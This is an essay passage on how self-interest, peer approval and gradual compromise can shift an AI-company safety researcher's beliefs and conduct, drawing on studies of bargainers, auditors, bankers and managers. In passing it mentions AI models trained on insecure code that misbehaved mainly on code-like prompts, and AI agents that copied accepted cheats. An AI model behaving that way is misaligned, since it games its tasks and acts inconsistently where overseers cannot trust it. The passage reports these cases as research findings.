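None of this shows that safety researchers have come to value the benchmarks themselves. Ruth may report a truthfulness score because reviewers expect one, or because she doesn't know that it tracks capability. Her choices after she finds out would be more informative. If the score was only a proxy for her, she should stop relying on it in her own decisions, even if she still has to report it in her papers. If she keeps choosing projects by how much they raise the score, and feels successful whenever it rises,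 she has probably come to value it for its own sake.

Keeping a measure at that distance takes effort. Nguyen told Mounk that he will always have to report his citation rates to administrators, but can choose whether to take them to heart. He also told the Tanner Humanities Center that he often slips back into thinking his purpose is to publish in prestigious journals. Martin (2026) points out in *Book Review* that *The Score* promises on its cover to explain how to stop playing somebody else's game, but Nguyen admits near the end that he doesn't have a great answer.

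## How self-interest shapes beliefs

Ruth could ignore every metric, care about preventing accidents as much as she did on her first day, and still approve a release she would once have opposed. This could happen if owning shares helped lower her estimate of the risk from 5% to 1%. She would then be acting against her values while believing that she was serving them.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has an interest in. It differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion, and from learning because she would have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence if her interests had been different.

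### How an interest gets into a belief

Few people can make themselves believe something just because it would be profitable. They need reasons, and self-interest can influence which reasons they end up with.

Self-interest can affect which evidence people look at. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania negotiate over pay, both sides appeal to what comparable districts pay. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study in which each side tended to see the districts that helped its case as the comparable ones. Autor (2006), in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, cautions that the negotiators may have answered strategically. But people also avoid evidence when they have nobody to impress. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, cite studies of people who put off being tested for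 serious diseases, apparently because not knowing made them less anxious.

Self-interest can also affect what people doubt. If Ruth gets a bad test result, she checks whether somebody set the test up wrongly, which is good practice. But if she checks good results less closely, she will throw out false alarms while keeping results that are wrongly reassuring.

Then Ruth has to decide when to stop looking. Suppose the studies of some safeguard are useless, so that each is as likely to favour a release as to oppose it. Ruth reads one. If it favours the release, she stops, and if it doesn't, she reads a second and accepts its conclusion. She will end up in favour 75% of the time without misreading anything.

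Self-interest can also shape beliefs through memory. Schwardmann and colleagues mention a study of managers who misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident. If Ruth remembers the reassuring results better than the worrying ones, even a careful review of everything she remembers will favour the company.

Any of these habits is easy to defend in a particular case. It is sensible to recheck a result that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence, and everybody has to stop reading at some point. So examining one decision usually isn't enough to identify motivated reasoning. Researchers need to compare people who saw the same evidence but had different interests.

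### Bargainers who read the same case

Even that comparison can mislead, because people partly choose their interests. Someone who already thinks AI companies do good is more likely to join one. To avoid this problem, researchers can study cases where chance decides who has which interest, as in the lottery studies.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran an experiment about a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Participants worked in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and one as the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each had to pay legal fees for every five minutes that passed without one. If they failed to agree, they were bound by the ruling of a judge who had read the same pages and awarded $30,560.

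Before bargaining, the motorcyclist and the driver each guessed what the judge had awarded. In a 1993 version with 160 participants, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $14,527 more than the drivers', although everyone knew that the other side had read the same material. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

Stubbornness could also explain that last finding, because stubborn people might both make self-serving guesses and refuse to compromise, without the guesses causing the refusals. A 1995 version with 94 participants therefore varied when people learned which side they were on. Some learned their role before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. Everyone knew their role before negotiating. When people learned their roles first, the average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $25,000 wider. Of these pairs, 28%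 failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

So self-interest seems to have biased the participants mainly while they were reading. It did much less to change the views of people who gained a stake only after forming them.

The effect is probably smaller than it first appeared. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role before reading the case were again less likely to settle, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured there being no effect on settlement. The effect on participants' judgements replicated better, though it fell from 1.09 to 0.65 standard deviations for their view of a fair settlement and from 0.93 to 0.39 for their guesses about the judge. Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication a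 success. They also found that the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlement, as you would expect if knowing their role biased how they read the case.

More information doesn't necessarily make people less biased. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), which reports an earlier experiment about wages, found that giving bargainers more background information made their views of fairness more self-serving. The extra information gives each side more facts to choose from. Ruth's access to internal test results could make her better informed than her critics, but it could also make it easier for her to find support for what she wants to believe.

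### Advisers who learn of their commission too early

Someone with a stake in a conclusion might understand the evidence but misreport it. Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen addressed this in *Bribing the Self* (2020), also by changing the order of events. Advisers recommended an investment to a client and could earn a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they assessed the investments, and others learned about it afterwards. Both groups had the same reason to lie, but the commission could influence only the first group's assessment.

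In a version with 900 online workers, which Schwardmann and colleagues summarise, advisers who knew about the commission first were about 34 percentage points more likely to believe the client would prefer the investment that paid it. The advisers earned nothing for reporting this belief accurately, so some may have been justifying their advice rather than saying what they thought.

A smaller experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017), with 99 participants, dealt with that problem by having advisers invest for themselves. Those who had been offered a commission to recommend an asset were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it with their own money than those who hadn't. An adviser who was only deceiving clients would have no reason to buy the asset. The experiment is a version of the check suggested earlier for Ruth, which was to find out whether she takes the same view when it earns her nothing.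 That check would wrongly clear her if her incentives had changed her beliefs, because she would then defend the release even to her closest friend.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

The participants in these experiments were mostly amateurs playing a role for about an hour. Schwardmann and colleagues looked for the same effect in people who argue well and care about winning. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, on 19 motions about subjects such as geoengineering and the regulation of technology companies. The organisers assigned sides at random, and the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare.

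Just before speaking, the debaters judged how likely certain factual claims were to be true, predicted which side would win the same debate in other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The researchers paid them for accurate judgments and predictions.

| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the proposition | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
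| Confidence that the proposition wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Money for a charity on the proposition's side (nine-step scale) | 0.10 steps (not significant) | 0.20 steps |

The points are percentage points of probability. These effects are about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies, perhaps because journals prefer striking results or because laboratory researchers choose topics with a lot of room for bias. They are still larger than you might expect from spending fifteen minutes with a randomly assigned opinion. On the factual questions, the side a debater was assigned affected their answers more than whether the motion suited their politics.

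Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably close the gap. The debaters could name more opposing arguments afterwards than before, so they had been listening. At the two online competitions, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, after at least one debate on something else, and the gap was still 80% as large as it had been just after the debates. The researchers did not follow the debaters any longer than that, so we can't tell from this study whether they still held these views a month later.

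Of the three measures, giving money to a charity is the closest to what someone cares about, and it moved least. Before the debates, the effect on giving was too small to distinguish from chance, though supervision was weaker online and some debaters may have rushed this part of the survey. This fits the idea that self-interest changes beliefs more easily than values, but it is weak evidence because what people give also depends on what they believe the charity will achieve.

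Much of the bias seems to come from not looking for the weaknesses in one's own side. Debaters thought of more arguments for their own side and didn't allow for having searched harder for them. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found something similar when they reran the motorcycle case with 49 pairs of business students and asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest. The average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was $4,676 for these pairs and $21,783 for the rest. The students could evidently see the weaknesses but hadn't looked for them until asked.

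The remedy is less dependable than this suggests. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) tested it on 468 law students. It reduced the bias in their predictions of the ruling but not in their views of what would be fair. The paper also describes a study of practising lawyers with real cases, where the remedy didn't work at all, possibly because people resist it more when they have a lot invested in the outcome. Ruth has more invested than the students did.

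### How small biases add up

A bias of seven percentage points is small, and would matter to Ruth mainly if it happened repeatedly. A simple calculation shows how large the combined effect could be.

Suppose Ruth starts out thinking it is equally likely that her company does more harm than good and that it doesn't. Her odds of net harm are 1 to 1. When she learns something new, she should update like this:

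$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of the news if the company does net harm}}{\text{probability of the news if it does not}}$$

If the news is uninformative, it is equally probable either way. The fraction is 1 and her odds should stay where they are. But suppose she shades each item by 10% in the company's favour, so that she multiplies by 0.9. After ten uninformative items, her odds are

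$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

or 0.35 to 1, which is a probability of 0.35/1.35, or about 26%. She has gone from even odds to thinking the company is probably fine, and she has learned nothing.

Ruth would have trouble noticing. The first item moves her only from 50% to 47%. That is slightly less than the shift among the debaters, whose two sides each moved about three and a half points, opening a gap of seven. A colleague who checked her reading of any one item would probably find it reasonable.

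Shading can also hide real evidence. Suppose the ten items each point slightly towards harm, with a fraction of 1.1.

| Ten items, starting from 50% | Read fairly | Shaded by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 50% | 26% |
| Each slightly suggests harm | 72% | 47% |

In the bottom row, a fair reader would become rather worried, while Ruth would sincerely say that she had looked at ten pieces of evidence and they had roughly cancelled out.

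The calculation's weak point is its assumption that she shades every item by the same amount. Her bias might fade once she has reached a comfortable conclusion, or a sceptical friend might correct her. The debaters' views of the facts didn't move further apart during an hour of arguing, so more material doesn't always add to the effect. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether small biases build up over years. The calculation shows only that a small bias could explain a large change of mind.

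### Auditors, doctors and sponsored research

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, which puts auditors in much the same position as a safety researcher reviewing her employer's model. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounting in five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the others imagined that they worked for a different firm doing business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to conclude that the company's accounts followed the rules.

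Nobody's fee depended on the answer, so the experiment may understate the pressure on a real auditor. But a real auditor can be sued for approving bad accounts. Some participants may simply have answered as they thought an auditor in that role would.

The evidence on doctors comes from real decisions but shows only a correlation. *Pharmaceutical Industry-Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) covered nearly 280,000 American doctors and four brand-name drugs. Doctors who had accepted a single meal from a drug's maker, usually worth less than $20, prescribed that drug more than doctors who hadn't. The odds of choosing it over its alternatives were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug and more than twice as high for an antidepressant.

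A free sandwich is unlikely to have bought a doctor's loyalty. Sales representatives may prefer to invite doctors who already like the drug, and those doctors may be more willing to attend. The meal also usually includes a talk about the drug, so some doctors may have changed their prescribing because of what they heard. Hearing only the manufacturer's side is a poor way to learn about a drug, but doctors persuaded this way need not have wanted to believe it.

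Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. A company can produce this pattern without influencing any scientist's beliefs, by funding trials of its most promising drugs, comparing them with weak alternatives, or not publishing the failures. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often than other studies' did, which fits better with biased interpretation. But a scientist who knows what the sponsor hopes to read might be overstating the results on purpose.

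In at least one case, people gained a large and lasting interest almost by chance. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Di Tella and others of squatters, some of whom received legal title to their land for reasons that had little to do with them. The new owners came to hold more favourable beliefs about markets. They may have been protecting what they had gained, or owning land may have taught them something. The Swedish lottery winners, by contrast, didn't become any more likely to believe that hard work brings success. A lottery prize is hard to mistake for something you earned, but people may make that mistake about title to land they have lived on and looked after. Ruth's shares are more like the land, because they are part of her pay.

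### Do intelligence and expertise protect people?

Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed less than half as much bias as the others on matters of fact, but the two groups were equally biased about the strength of their own side's case.

Evidence from lawyers' real cases gives less reason for optimism. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane analysed 2,054 cases that went to trial or arbitration after the parties turned down a settlement offer. According to Stark and Milyavsky, in 61% of cases the plaintiff did no better than the offer they had refused, and in 24% the defendant did no better, though defendants' mistakes cost far more on average. These error rates did not vary with a lawyer's years of experience or the ranking of their law school. However, the study includes only cases that failed to settle, so if experienced lawyers are better at recognising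 a good offer, it would miss many of their best decisions. Some of the errors may also have been reasonable gambles that went badly.

Intelligence might even strengthen this bias, because a clever person can find more fault with an unwelcome result. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by showing 1,111 American adults a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more likely to read it correctly. When the same numbers were about gun control, being good with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided.

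Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reach a different conclusion in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*. In the research they review, people's tendency to favour their own side has very little to do with their intelligence. Part of the disagreement may come from testing people on political topics, about which they already have opinions and some grounds for them. Someone who distrusts a surprising table about gun control may be relying on prior knowledge, which isn't necessarily a bias.

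Temperament may affect this bias more than ability does. Stark and Milyavsky measured how strongly their law students preferred a clear answer to an ambiguous one. Those with a strong preference were more biased towards their assigned side, both in predicting the ruling and in judging what would be fair. This might be a reason to worry less about a researcher who is comfortable saying she doesn't know, but the evidence comes from one simulated case.

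Knowing about the bias does little to reduce it. In one version of the motorcycle case, the researchers warned participants about the bias, but this changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. Babcock and colleagues wrote that people expected to see the bias in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Debaters knew about the bias too. Judges at the competitions predicted its average size quite well, although they overestimated the effect on factual beliefs by about a third. Reading these studies may therefore not protect researchers from the bias.

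Paying people to be accurate hasn't worked well either. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for a correct answer from €5 to €50 and found no clear effect. In a simulated criminal case described by Stark and Milyavsky, a €100 reward also didn't reduce the bias in students' predictions of the ruling. One explanation is that bias costs people little money. With a €50 prize, it lowered each debater's expected winnings by about €2 compared with what the judges would have won. Debaters whose beliefs matched the side they had drawn also scored slightly better, so believing your own case may help you. Ruth is in a similar position if sincere enthusiasm helps her get promoted and nobody pays her for having been right about a risk.

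### Questions with slow answers

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, so a few months of records will show if she tends to underestimate the chance of rain. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience corrects litigants this way. Litigants would have to go to trial repeatedly and keep getting less than they expected to discover their bias, and even then they might conclude that the judges were unfair.

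Some of Ruth's questions are like the forecaster's. If she thinks a safeguard will block a known attack, she can try the attack that afternoon. But she may never find out whether her company makes a catastrophe more likely, because that depends on what would have happened if the company hadn't existed.

Events do little to correct even her estimate of the risk from a single release. Suppose she thinks the chance of an accident per release is equally likely to be 5% or 1%. Ten releases without an accident would happen about 60% of the time if the true chance were 5%, and about 90% of the time if it were 1%. After seeing them, she should therefore lower her probability for the higher figure from 50% to about 40%. Shading ten uninformative reports by 10% each would instead lower it from 50% to 26%. Without shading, she would need to see about 26 accident-free releases to reach 26%.

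On a question like this, how she reads ambiguous reports can easily affect her beliefs more than anything that happens. Her prior commitment to safety doesn't help much, because it affects how bad she thinks an accident would be, not how likely she thinks it is.

Fast feedback only partly corrects the bias. Debaters learn how they ranked after every round, yet the experienced ones were still too confident in whichever side they had drawn. Even so, if self-interest has changed Ruth's beliefs, she should still be a good judge of whether a particular safeguard works. Her views should have shifted most on whether the company does more good than harm, because there she has the most at stake and the least chance of being proved wrong.

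## How colleagues and gradual compromise change conduct

When Ruth says in a meeting whether she thinks her company makes a catastrophe more likely, she sees within seconds how her colleagues react, though she may never find out if she was right. Their reactions could influence her even if she owned no shares.

### Approval as a reward

Steven Byrnes thinks the brain treats other people's approval as a reward in its own right, much as it treats food. In *Social drives 1*, he calls this "Approval Reward". The signal is positive when we believe that people we like or admire think well of us, and negative when we believe they think badly of us. It differs from sympathy, which rewards us when our friends are happy, whether or not they are thinking about us.

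People can enjoy others' approval even when they are alone. Suppose you realise that a confusing remark an important person made to you an hour ago was a compliment. You feel the pleasure now, and only a thought has produced it. Byrnes suspects that many people think about how they would look to someone they admire, thousands of times a day and often without noticing, and that the small reward they get is what we call pride. For example, if your friends like baggy jeans, you can enjoy a little of their approval while getting dressed alone.

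This would explain how a group could change what someone wants as well as what she says. For example, Ruth finishes a safety review at home on a Sunday. If the colleagues she admires prize speed, she may briefly imagine their approval of her finishing early, and the pleasure of that makes her a little more inclined to finish early next time. You would then learn less than you might hope from watching what she does in private, because she imagines her colleagues' reactions even when she is alone.

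Approval could also affect which of her desires she regards as her own. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Among friends who admire walkers, this person thinks of walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit. Among bookish friends, they think the reverse. This would explain Pope's suggestion that other people's feedback could influence which parts of ourselves we endorse.

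People care more about the approval of those they admire. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. So a company's influence on Ruth should depend heavily on whether she admires the people there, and a famous founder might affect her more than her own manager does. Byrnes, who is fairly independent-minded by their own account, has felt an unusually strong pull to please famous people they admired.

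People can also avoid disapproval without changing what they do. They can stop mentioning a subject, find new friends, or come to see a critic as an enemy whose opinion doesn't matter. If Ruth's old friends wince whenever she talks about her job, she may start seeing less of them. She would then lose the people most likely to admire her for objecting to a release.

The neuroscience behind Byrnes's account is only partly established. Researchers have good evidence that brains learn from reward signals, and have identified cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, that are active when an animal is hungry. Byrnes proposes that a similar circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces the rewards of sympathy and approval, but describes its neuron groups as hypothesised. The explanation of how that circuit leads to pride and self-image is also conjecture, supported mostly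 by everyday examples. The description of behaviour could still be right even if the proposal about the circuit is wrong.

The account is also rather flexible. Byrnes explains rebels as people who follow the norms of some other group they admire, perhaps characters in films, and this seems to fit almost any rebel. But the account makes one prediction that could fail, because Byrnes holds that a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. If Ruth left the company and came to admire people who found its hurry silly, her pride in working fast should fade. If her pride survived for years among those people, something other than approval would have to be sustaining it.

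### Bankers reminded of their jobs

A workplace also has norms that don't depend on any one admired person. Some economists think of people as having several identities, such as parent, churchgoer and banker, each with its own norms. In this view, a person follows the norms of whichever identity is uppermost in their mind.

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. About half answered seven questions about their jobs, such as which bank employed them. The rest answered questions about other things, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants were paid only if their total was at least as high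 as that of a randomly chosen person from a pilot study. The researchers couldn't tell whether any particular person had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses.

The bankers who had answered questions about television and the like reported wins 51.6% of the time, which is close enough to half. Those reminded of their jobs reported 58.2%. If people lied only in their own favour, we can work out the share $m$ of losing tosses that they reported as wins:

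$$0.5 + 0.5m = 0.582, \quad\text{so}\quad m \approx 0.16.$$

They turned about one losing toss in six into a win. The gap between the groups was about two-thirds of a toss per person.

The questions about work went to a randomly chosen group, so the gap can't have arisen because dishonest people go into banking. The bank also doesn't seem to have made its staff dishonest in general, since the other group told the truth. Cohn and colleagues also found no significant effect when they reminded 133 people in other industries of their jobs, or when they asked 222 students about banking.

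Bankers reminded of their jobs agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success. Of the results, this comes closest to a change in values, but a few survey questions produced it within minutes, and it could presumably disappear as quickly. The bankers seem to have one set of standards for work and another for home, somewhat like the models trained on insecure code, which misbehaved mainly when a prompt looked like code.

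Other researchers then failed to find the effect elsewhere. In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) ran much the same experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Reminding them of their jobs did not significantly change the number of wins they reported. Among Asia Pacific bankers who hadn't heard of such research, those reminded of their jobs reported an average of 5.3 wins out of ten and the others 5.2. That sample was nearly five times as large as the original one, so an effect of the original size would have been hard to miss. The reminder didn't make bankers more materialistic either.

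The two teams disagree about what this means. *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) reports the reply from Cohn and colleagues, who pointed out that the bank they studied had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes and that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to agree to a second study. They have a point, because the second team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two agreed, both commercial banks (*Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019).

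The Middle Eastern result is also hard to interpret because the reminder may not have worked. Both teams checked whether people had banking on their minds by asking them to complete word fragments, such as two blanks followed by "ock". Of the 71 Middle Eastern bankers reminded of their jobs, 47 wrote "clock" and two wrote "stock". That could mean the reminder failed, or only that employees of a commercial bank don't think much about stocks.

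But the original result could also have been partly luck. *Dishonesty*, Rahwan's (2022) thesis on these experiments, suggests that the first study may have been too small to detect such an effect reliably. So we can't tell whether the bank Cohn and colleagues studied had unusually bad norms or their result was a false positive.

Neither possibility would justify saying that well-paid industries corrupt people. Cohn and colleagues wrote in their paper that the results suggest the prevailing culture in banking favours dishonest behaviour. In their own summary of the study, they say more cautiously that it would take a random sample of the whole industry to show that banking in general has such a culture. Likewise, learning about the norms at Ruth's company would require studying that company, and companies with the worst norms have the most reason to refuse to be studied.

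### Managers who do what the boss wants

In the early 1980s, after dozens of American companies had turned him down, the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed more than a hundred managers, mainly at a textile company, a chemical company and a public-relations firm. His book *Moral Mazes* (1988) reports that it was hard to say who deserved credit for a result, so a manager's career depended on pleasing the right superiors. One former executive told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you".

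Jackall also described an executive who discovered financial manipulation at his company, reported it, and lost his job. When Jackall told managers at other companies about the case, they tended to fault the executive for being naive about how organisations work and for making trouble for people who had to get on with their lives. They may have disapproved of fraud as much as anyone, but they were judging whether reporting it had been prudent. Jackall thought that managers generally set aside at work the morality they followed at home.

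Jackall's account is more detailed and more recognisable than a coin-tossing experiment, but it can't show that the companies changed anyone. He met his managers after they had been in their jobs for years, and people who care little about right and wrong may rise faster. Researchers would need to follow people from the start to distinguish that from real change. Jackall also studied only a few companies and disguised them, so his account is hard to check. Managers may also exaggerate their cynicism when talking to a sociologist.

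The book suggests one reason Ruth might be at risk even in a company full of decent people. If nobody can tell for years whether a safety review was good, her manager has to judge her by something else, and that may well be how easy she is to work with.

### How small compromises grow

The executive in Jackall's story faced a clear choice. Perhaps more often, people end up doing something seriously wrong through a series of steps, none of which looks much worse than the one before.

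Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process moral seduction in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They wanted to explain how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 exposed a major accounting fraud. They imagine an auditor who audits the same client for four years.

| Year | What the client does | What the auditor does |
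|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a practice at the edge of what the rules allow | Doesn't demand a change |
| 2 | Goes just past the edge | Looks away, feeling a need to justify last year's decision |
| 3 | Clearly breaks the rules | Approves the accounts to avoid admitting the earlier errors, and hopes the client will fix the problem |
| 4 | Hides what it has done | Helps to hide it |

Moore and colleagues offer this sequence as a hypothesis and have no record of a real auditor going through it, but several features of the job make it plausible. An auditor who speaks up faces a certain and immediate loss, such as an angry client, while one who keeps quiet only risks disgrace later. People facing that kind of choice often gamble on keeping quiet. People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors mostly approve or reject what a client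 has written. Ruth is in the same position when she reviews another team's release plan.

The auditor's values needn't change at any point. In the first two years, the auditor may sincerely think the accounts are acceptable, which is ordinary motivated reasoning. By the fourth, the auditor knows better and is afraid of being found out, but could still care about honest accounts and be miserable. An outsider who saw only the cover-up would probably conclude that the auditor had stopped caring.

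Standards can also slip without anyone having a past mistake to hide. Suppose Ruth's company has a rule that it will delay any model that fails more than 5% of its safety tests. A model fails 5.5%, and she lets it through because the difference is trivial. The next fails about 6%, which is hardly worse than the one she has just approved. If each exception is 10% looser than the last, then by the tenth she is approving a model that fails

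$$5\% \times 1.1^{10} \approx 13\%$$

of its tests. She would have rejected that model on her first day. Her mistake is to compare each case with the previous exception, and a newcomer who compared it with the written rule would notice at once.

Dishonesty may also feel less bad with practice. Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, reported that people's self-serving dishonesty grew as they repeated it. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review, describes the task. People lay in a brain scanner and estimated how much money was in pictures of jars of pennies. In some rounds they could gain by giving a wrong estimate, and their estimates became more dishonest as the rounds went on. Activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, fell as this happened, and a larger fall from one round to the next predicted a larger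 increase in dishonesty in the following round.

The amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, so its falling activity may not reflect a fading conscience. People may also have grown bolder because they kept lying and nothing happened. The escalation may depend on the details of the task, too. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022) describes an experiment in which dishonesty tended, if anything, to decline over time. The paper suggests that payment might explain the difference, since Garrett and colleagues paid people for one randomly chosen round, while people in the later experiment were paid for all the rounds they got right. If a detail like that can reverse the trend, we shouldn't assume that small lies generally lead to bigger ones.

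Evidence from auditing is closer to Ruth's situation, though it doesn't isolate the effect of escalation. Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors became less independent and made worse decisions the longer they had worked with a client. Either past compromises or friendship could explain this. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which being affiliated with someone who had a stake in the answer was enough to shift people's private judgements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. An auditor who has come to like a client may therefore become less independent even without earlier mistakes to justify.

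### How far to trust research on dishonesty

Rahwan notes that some influential findings about honesty have failed to replicate and that others turned out to rest on fabricated data. Priming, which uses subtle reminders to influence people, was one of the first areas where psychologists noticed how often replications failed. The banker experiment used priming, so there was reason to be cautious about it even before anyone repeated it.

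The results that hold up better are less dramatic. In many experiments, people who could lie for money without getting caught lied much less than they could have. In one of Rahwan's own experiments, making the reward 500 times larger raised the number of wins people reported by less than 5%. This is mildly reassuring about Ruth's bonus, but it provides little evidence about her colleagues' influence. The fear of disappointing people one sees every day is central to the theory of moral seduction, and someone tossing a coin alone has nobody to disappoint.

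The banker study and the penny jars are each weak evidence on their own. We have several believable accounts of how colleagues could change a person's conduct, but poor estimates of how often or how much they do. The experiments in which AI agents copied accepted cheats can't improve those estimates, because the agents aren't people.

### When the group shares the values

None of these processes has to make people worse. If Ruth's colleagues admire a reviewer who holds up a release over one doubtful result, she can feel proud of being careful, even at home on a Sunday. Wanting to justify past decisions can also help. Someone who refused to approve a model that failed 6% of its tests would find it awkward to approve a similar one a month later. Cohn and colleagues suggest that banks could use group pressure to enforce good conduct, once their staff agree on what good conduct is.

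Approval is especially useful when an action's consequences take a long time to appear. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper about how early humans might have acquired norms, gives the example of a farmer whose crop fails. The cause could be the farmer's technique, the seed, the soil or the weather, and after a year it is hard to tell which. A more experienced farmer can frown at bad technique as it happens. Similarly, a good colleague can object to a careless review years before it leads to an accident.

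Learning from other people's disapproval works only if they know better and want the learner to succeed. An experienced farmer has seen crops fail, but nobody has seen an AI system cause the kind of catastrophe Ruth worries about, so her colleagues' approval may reflect shared assumptions rather than anything they have learned.

That is as true of people who worry about AI as of people who sell it. Ruth has friends in safety research from before she joined the company, and they too have people they admire and views they expect a serious person to hold. Suppose they respect her for putting the chance of an accident at 5% and would think less of her if she said 1%. If good evidence then showed that the chance was 2%, she might go on saying 5%, and even believing it. To an outsider, her values would seem to have survived the company's influence, when in fact she was holding on to a mistaken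 belief because her friends approved of it.

Those friends may also have influenced the views she held when she joined. If she becomes less worried after moving from a circle that rewards worry to one that rewards confidence, she may have been conforming in both.

A good cause doesn't necessarily make people more truthful, either. When Rahwan and colleagues let some of the Asia Pacific bankers win money for a charity instead of themselves, those bankers did not report a significantly different number of wins from the bankers playing for themselves. A safety researcher who exaggerates an alarming result may gain nothing personally and believe she is helping to prevent a disaster, and her friends may admire her for it.

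Whether an audience keeps people honest seems to depend partly on how easily they can predict its views. Moore and colleagues draw on laboratory research into accountability, in which people who had to justify themselves to an audience with known opinions tended to shift towards those opinions and find reasons for doing so. People were more self-critical when they respected the audience but couldn't easily guess what it thought. Ruth can guess what both her managers and her old friends want to hear about the next release. She would probably think hardest about her decision if she had to explain it to someone she respects whose view she can't predict.

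## Long-term studies: do people change, or do different people stay?

An hour-long experiment can't show how several years at a company affect someone's values. To find that out, researchers have to survey people over a long period, but a group's average answers can change just because some people leave and others stay, even if nobody's values change.

Suppose a company has 100 safety staff. Half of them rate their concern about catastrophic risk at 8 out of 10 and half at 4, so the average is 6. Over two years, 30 of the more concerned staff leave and 5 of the others do. The average among the remaining 65 is

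$$\frac{20 \times 8 + 45 \times 4}{65} \approx 5.2,$$

although nobody has changed their mind. If the company then hires 35 people who rate their concern at 4, the average falls to 4.8. A journalist who compared the two staff surveys could easily conclude that working there had made people complacent.

Selection can also hide drift. If everyone's concern fell by a point while 33 of the less concerned staff left, the average would stay at about 6.

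A study that followed only the people who stayed on the safety team would also miss the change if Ruth stopped caring about accidents and moved to a product team.

### How much adults' values change

Most of the long-term research uses a list of ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. They include power, achievement, security, self-direction (thinking and acting independently), benevolence (caring for people close to you) and universalism (caring about everyone, and about nature). People rate how important each value is to them. Researchers then usually subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings to see which values that person puts above others.

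Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with conflicting ones on opposite sides. *The structure of intraindividual value change*, which reports four long-term studies, found that when one value becomes more important to a person, compatible values tend to rise slightly and conflicting values tend to fall. So if Ruth's job had made her value power more, we would expect her to value universalism less. If only her rating for power rose, that might be noise.

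Few studies have followed adults for long. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two that have done so across most of the lifespan. One of them, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. When the researchers ranked people by how much they cared about a given value, the rankings at the start and end had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean that nobody had changed places.

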